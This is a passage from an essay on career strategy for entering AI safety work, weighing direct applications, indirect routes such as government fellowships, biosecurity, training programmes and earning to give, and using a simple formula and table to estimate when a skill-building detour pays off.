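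Most people are best at what they already do, so advice to follow personal fit can justify never moving. A health economist with ten years' experience will look better suited to health than to AI policy. But that experience may be rare in AI policy, and if employers can't find enough analysts, the economist could still do more good as an average AI policy analyst than by staying in health. The economist should estimate how much better they would be than the next candidate in each job, not just ask where they feel most competent.

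People can also fool themselves into favoring an AI job. Todd warns that it is very convenient to conclude that the most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing AI company that pays extremely well. Someone who reaches that conclusion should have a specific plan for what they will do there and a reason they couldn't do it elsewhere.

Applying is a fairly quick way to test fit. Suppose the health economist adds 1.5 units a year now, would add 3.7 in a hard-to-fill AI post and would stay for three years. The move would gain 6.6 units, so a 2% chance of an offer is worth 0.13. An application that takes 40 hours uses about 2% of a working year, so taking that time from the present job would lose 0.03 units. 80,000 Hours encourages people to apply for jobs they don't expect to get, because many underestimate themselves and hiring involves a lot of chance. But an applicant two standard deviations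 above the average has about an 81% chance of being the best of ten applicants and only a 10% chance of being the best of 100, so even very good people should expect many rejections.

People lose far more if they resign before receiving an offer. At least three of the professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs to try to enter AI safety while supporting families, and seven said they had reached a point where they could no longer justify the effort. If the health economist resigned and spent a year looking, they would lose 1.5 units of good and a year's pay. To make up for the lost good alone, resigning would have to raise the chance of getting the AI post by about 23 percentage points.

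## Which indirect routes lead into AI work, and when are they better than going straight in?

Many of the professionals who struggled to get AI safety jobs were trying to move straight from other careers. They could instead take a support job, build skills in government or security first, or work on another cause that AI is changing. People can also recruit, train or pay others to do the central work.

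### Operations and communications

Many organisations told 80,000 Hours that the staff they most lacked were people who could manage, hire, keep accounts and find offices. 80,000 Hours also lists communications as a major gap and sees some demand for lawyers, economists and historians. Todd says people can move into such work within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. That seems optimistic for senior posts, given how long some experienced applicants have spent looking. It is more believable for an accountant or an employment lawyer, who needs to know less about AI than someone running a research fellowship.

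*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) describes how Aric Floyd, who came from film and television acting, left a workshop in 2022 convinced that AI safety mattered but doubtful about theoretical research. He did several short stints of organising and teaching, and a colleague from one of them later brought him to 80,000 Hours, where he hosts the video series *AI in Context*.

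The videos' effect is hard to determine, but communication does seem to change careers. In 2023, Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, which funds recruitment and training, surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. 20% named 80,000 Hours among the four biggest influences on their careers, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about AI early. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and it didn't survey people who had read the same material and done something else.

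### Skills from government and security

MATS Research interviewed hiring managers and funders in late 2025, and they said that candidates for governance jobs most lacked direct experience of government. Many strong technical candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch, and they can't learn enough of this by reading. So two years in a federal agency might help them more than two years of AI courses.

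The Horizon Fellowship places people in American agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for one to two years. According to Horizon's own review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), it moved over 150 people into technology policy in three years. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reports that over 90% of alumni went on to full-time policy or government jobs. These are good results, and fellows do useful work from the start. But the figures come from Horizon and cover technologies besides AI, and many fellows presumably wanted policy careers anyway.

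Other people gained their experience before they became interested in AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* includes an interview with a Horizon leader who was doing a political science PhD unrelated to technology when they became convinced that AI would matter. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list from an AI policy think tank, includes a Marine Corps pilot with over 800 flight hours and a professor of public administration. These people show that outside experience can be valuable, but not that someone who already wants to work on AI should spend ten years acquiring it.

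This route also depends on politicians' trust. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and presented the placements as a way for the effective altruism movement to gain power. If enough politicians come to agree, fewer offices may be willing to take fellows.

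Security skills are in demand too. AI companies asked for them in nearly half their posts on 80,000 Hours' job board. The evidence of demand for hardware and economics skills is thinner, and is mostly employers and advisers saying they would like more people with those skills.

### Where another cause meets AI

Biosecurity appeals to Todd because people largely agree on what would help, whereas in AI alignment they often dispute whether a project helps or hurts. On The Cognitive Revolution, he described several projects that need builders more than AI researchers. One is to sequence the DNA in wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially, which could reveal a previously unknown pathogen. Another is to test whether gene synthesis companies would fill a dangerous order. A third is to stockpile better masks, so that supermarket staff would still come to work in a pandemic that killed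 10% of those infected.

Jeff Kaufman's pathogen-detection project is work of this kind. Such work already reduces a danger that AI is increasing, so a person who takes the job doesn't have to move into AI later, which spares them the main risk of a detour.

Work on AI and animals is a much less established path, with no record of careers comparable to Horizon's. Dickens roughly estimated that the next dollar there does four times as much good as in AI safety generally. Some of the work may not need a career change. Vaintrob and West spent only a few days advising Anima International.

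### Recruiting and training others

Ryan Kidd was doing a physics PhD when he joined the pilot of the MATS fellowship. He sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve it, and has co-led the programme since late 2022. MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years. It reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research.

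The argument for this route is that one person can bring many others into the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has seven staff. It has reached at least 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now work full-time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. That is about 14 per member of staff. If the recruits are as able as the staff, the courses need to have brought in only seven people who would not otherwise have joined, or 0.7% of the thousand, to match what the staff could have done by working in the field themselves.

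That margin is wide enough to allow for a good deal of scepticism, and some is needed. BlueDot's alumni would make up between a third and a half of the field on the latest count, so either the definition of an AI safety job is broad or many of them would have joined anyway. The extra recruits also need jobs. Two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 but only around 300 will complete fellowships in anything else, so one more research applicant may just displace another. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it.

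Bergal thinks many of the latest hires at groups such as METR and Redwood Research would do more good founding or helping to lead a training organisation. Bergal's job is to fund such organisations, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood and would lose some of those hires, agreed that anyone capable of it should strongly consider it, though he didn't know how many people are capable. One drawback is that people move from research or policy into recruiting more easily than they move back. One reader proposed that a funder insure people against this by paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their attempt failed and they couldn't find another decent job.

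### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. The first year's donations can fund work immediately.

Whether earning to give does more good than a job in AI safety depends on whether money or people are scarcer. The AI role from the previous section produces 10 units of good a year, and the next candidate is 90% as good, so taking the job adds 1 unit. Someone who instead earns enough elsewhere to pay for a second such post adds 9 units if that candidate fills it. But if the employer has the money and can't find anyone suitable, taking the job adds 10 units and donating adds nothing.

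80,000 Hours recommends donating and gives METR as an example, because METR has far more promising projects than staff to run them. That sounds to me more like a reason to work at METR than to donate to it. A donation would help only if the money let METR hire more engineers.

Earning to give is a weak plan for a graduate whose high-earning years are a decade off, because so much AI wealth is on its way to charity. It suits someone who already earns a lot and would fund work that the new AI donors avoid or are likely to neglect. The largest current example of earning to give is Anthropic's staff and founders, but most of their pledged money hasn't yet reached a charity. The best-known past example is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose actions Bergal counts among the movement's substantial harms.

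### How long does a detour take to pay off?

Building skills elsewhere first costs years of AI work. Suppose someone who goes straight in does 1 unit of good a year. A detour lasts d years, during which they do v units a year. Afterwards they have a probability p of moving into AI work, where they do m units a year. If T years of useful work remain, counting the detour itself, the detour is better when

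v × d + p × m × (T − d) > T

As long as p × m is above 1, this means

T > d × (p × m − v) / (p × m − 1)

A two-year detour that doubles later output but produces nothing on the way is better than going straight in only if more than four years remain, assuming it always leads to AI work. If the chance of moving into AI work afterwards is 70%, more than seven years must remain.

| Detour | Chance of moving into AI | Years needed if the detour produces nothing | Years needed if it is half as useful as AI work |
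|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, output doubles | 100% | 4 | 3 |
| 2 years, output doubles | 70% | 7 | 4.5 |
| 2 years, output doubles | 50% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 2 years, output triples | 70% | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 years, output rises by half | 70% | 42 | 22 |
| 4 years, output doubles | 70% | 14 | 9 |
| 1 year, output rises by a fifth | 100% | 6 | 3.5 |

The last row is Todd's example. He said that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive would make up for that year in four or five years, so it is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. But making up for the lost year takes five years of better work, or six years including the training. Over five years in total, the person produces 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 units instead of 5, unless the training year is itself worth at least 0.2.

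The table counts everyone who never moves into AI as doing no good afterwards, which is too pessimistic. If they would do half as much good in the other field, the seven-year threshold falls to about 5.6 years, and to 3.8 if the detour itself is also half as useful. The table's figures are also based on the person being able to get an AI job today. If they have only a 30% chance of getting one, and would achieve nothing otherwise, the threshold for a detour with a 70% chance of leading to an AI job falls to about 2.5 years. This may be the strongest argument for building skills elsewhere for people whom employers keep rejecting.

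Nobody knows how many useful years remain. If they have the same chance h of ending in any given year, a two-year detour that produces nothing on the way multiplies a person's expected output by

p × m × (1 − h)²

If the detour doubles output and leaves a 70% chance of moving into AI work, the result is 1.26 when h is 5%, 1.01 when h is 15% and 0.73 when h is 28%, the lowest rate consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast. So the detour is clearly worthwhile on Erdil's timeline but a mistake on Kokotajlo's. If useful AI work continues for some years after AGI, as Todd expects, h should be lower than the yearly chance that AGI arrives.

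### How many people make the move?

The field has absorbed many newcomers. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full-time on the risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. In October 2026, BlueDot Impact put the number of people trying "to make AI go well" at two to three thousand, though this may be a broader group.

The field grew roughly 50% a year from 2017 to 2025, which counts against long detours. At that pace it more than doubles in two years. If returns are logarithmic and the growth continues, a two-year detour that doubles a person's output would do about 15% less good than going straight in, even if they were certain to move into the field afterwards. The exception is a detour that leads to a part of the field that stays short of people, as government experience may.

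The 70% chance of moving was an assumption, and the available figures vary widely. Over 90% of Horizon's alumni stay in policy or government and about 80% of MATS's alumni stay in AI safety, but only about 14% of the people BlueDot has reached have full-time jobs in the field. Horizon and MATS choose a few people from many applicants and work with them for months, while BlueDot's figure includes people who only wanted to learn about the subject. Someone who takes an ordinary job at a bank and plans to move in two years has no programme to help them, so I would hesitate to assume even a 70% chance.

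The success rates are also less reliable than they look. MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in late 2025 and warned that the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. Its table shows 83% to 100% of respondents from each recent cohort at AI safety organisations, but its summary gives a range of 50% to over 80%. In a September job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS acknowledged that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

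Even an accurate placement rate wouldn't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. In an earlier survey by MATS, 24% of alumni said the programme had helped them publish at least a month sooner, and 8% said it had made the work much better. These gains are useful but much smaller than an 80% placement rate might suggest.

Nobody seems to have counted what share of entrants came from other careers. Most of the nine people whose stories Bergal tells found the subject at school or university, and a quarter of respondents to the 2023 survey named a university group as a major influence. Indirect routes are probably less common than the variety of backgrounds in the field suggests.

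The simplest way to avoid getting stuck on an indirect route is to keep it short. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) advertises support for mid-career professionals who need 3 to 12 months to change fields, and BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving a job to enter the field. A six-month transition that doubles output, with a 70% chance of success, is worthwhile if more than 1.75 years remain.

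### What if AI learns the skill first?

A detour can also fail because AI overtakes the skill it was meant to build. If a two-year detour doubles someone's output, but AI wipes out that advantage two years after they start AI work, the extra output at best makes up for the time lost, however many useful years remain.

One reader, in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, guessed that half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems at research. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that capable newcomers will use the same systems to catch up. The first reader agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but said that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors.

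Both could be right about different jobs. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior technical staff but more people who can judge which research is promising or coordinate large projects. Todd suggests building skills that remain necessary while AI does the rest of a job. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so AI that reads scans has made them more productive without replacing them, and their numbers in the United States have risen. Cash machines had a similar effect on bank tellers for 20 years, until online banking reduced the number of tellers. For someone with a ten-year horizon, a skill whose value rises for five years and then collapses may still be worth learning, provided that takes months rather than years.

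### Jobs at AI companies

A job at an AI company is an attractive indirect route because it can provide skills, money and influence over safety. But it may also speed up the technology that the person hopes to make safe, which would make v negative in the formula. If the job does half a unit of harm a year, the seven-year threshold rises to 9.5.

Even safety research can have this effect. Nathan Labenz, Todd's interviewer, gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers, which made them safer to use but also far more useful, and so attracted more money. Todd accepted that this happens but thought equally fast progress without safety research would be worse. He also pointed out that Redwood Research has done important work from outside the companies.

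On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd was more worried about what such jobs do to people. Most people can't keep working for a company whose mission they reject, and he noted that nearly all of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff have left over the years. Those who stay come to resemble their colleagues. He suggested writing down in advance what would make you leave, and giving the list to friends who will hold you to it.

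Training programmes also supply these companies with staff. A commenter from MATS said that eight alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if the average capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety worker does good. The commenter thought that one typical safety researcher might instead offset 100 people working on capabilities. That estimate comes from someone whose programme depends on it, and anyone who thinks alignment research can't succeed would reject it.

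### When is it better to stay?

Another reader of Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding homeless people should switch to AI, and had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to do so. One reply mentioned two doctors with public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk, and another said that talented people often stay out because they underestimate themselves. Both points are fair, but two successful examples are weak evidence about whether other doctors should switch.

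People can also stay in their current field and learn to use AI well. Todd expects managing teams of AI agents to be among the most valuable skills of the next few years, and thinks most fields use AI far less than they could. But he doubts that delivering malaria nets 10% more efficiently is the best use of that skill for someone who expects AGI soon, and would rather they work to ensure that poor countries share in the wealth AGI creates.

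Suppose the health economist from the previous section, who adds 1.5 units a year, could raise that to 1.8 by learning to use AI. The alternative is a year of retraining, followed by a 70% chance of an AI post and a 30% chance of returning to the old job at 1.5. If the AI post would otherwise be hard to fill and adds 3.7 units a year, leaving is better as long as more than about two and a half years remain. If the post adds 2 units a year, leaving is better only when more than 37 years remain.

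The economist should therefore leave only for an AI job that would add far more than the present one, not just for better pay or a more fashionable post. The case for staying is stronger if AI is about to make the present work more valuable. For instance, someone who knows how to run clinical trials in poor countries may be much harder to replace there than in an AI policy team, and that work would become more valuable if AI starts producing new drugs faster than anyone can test them.
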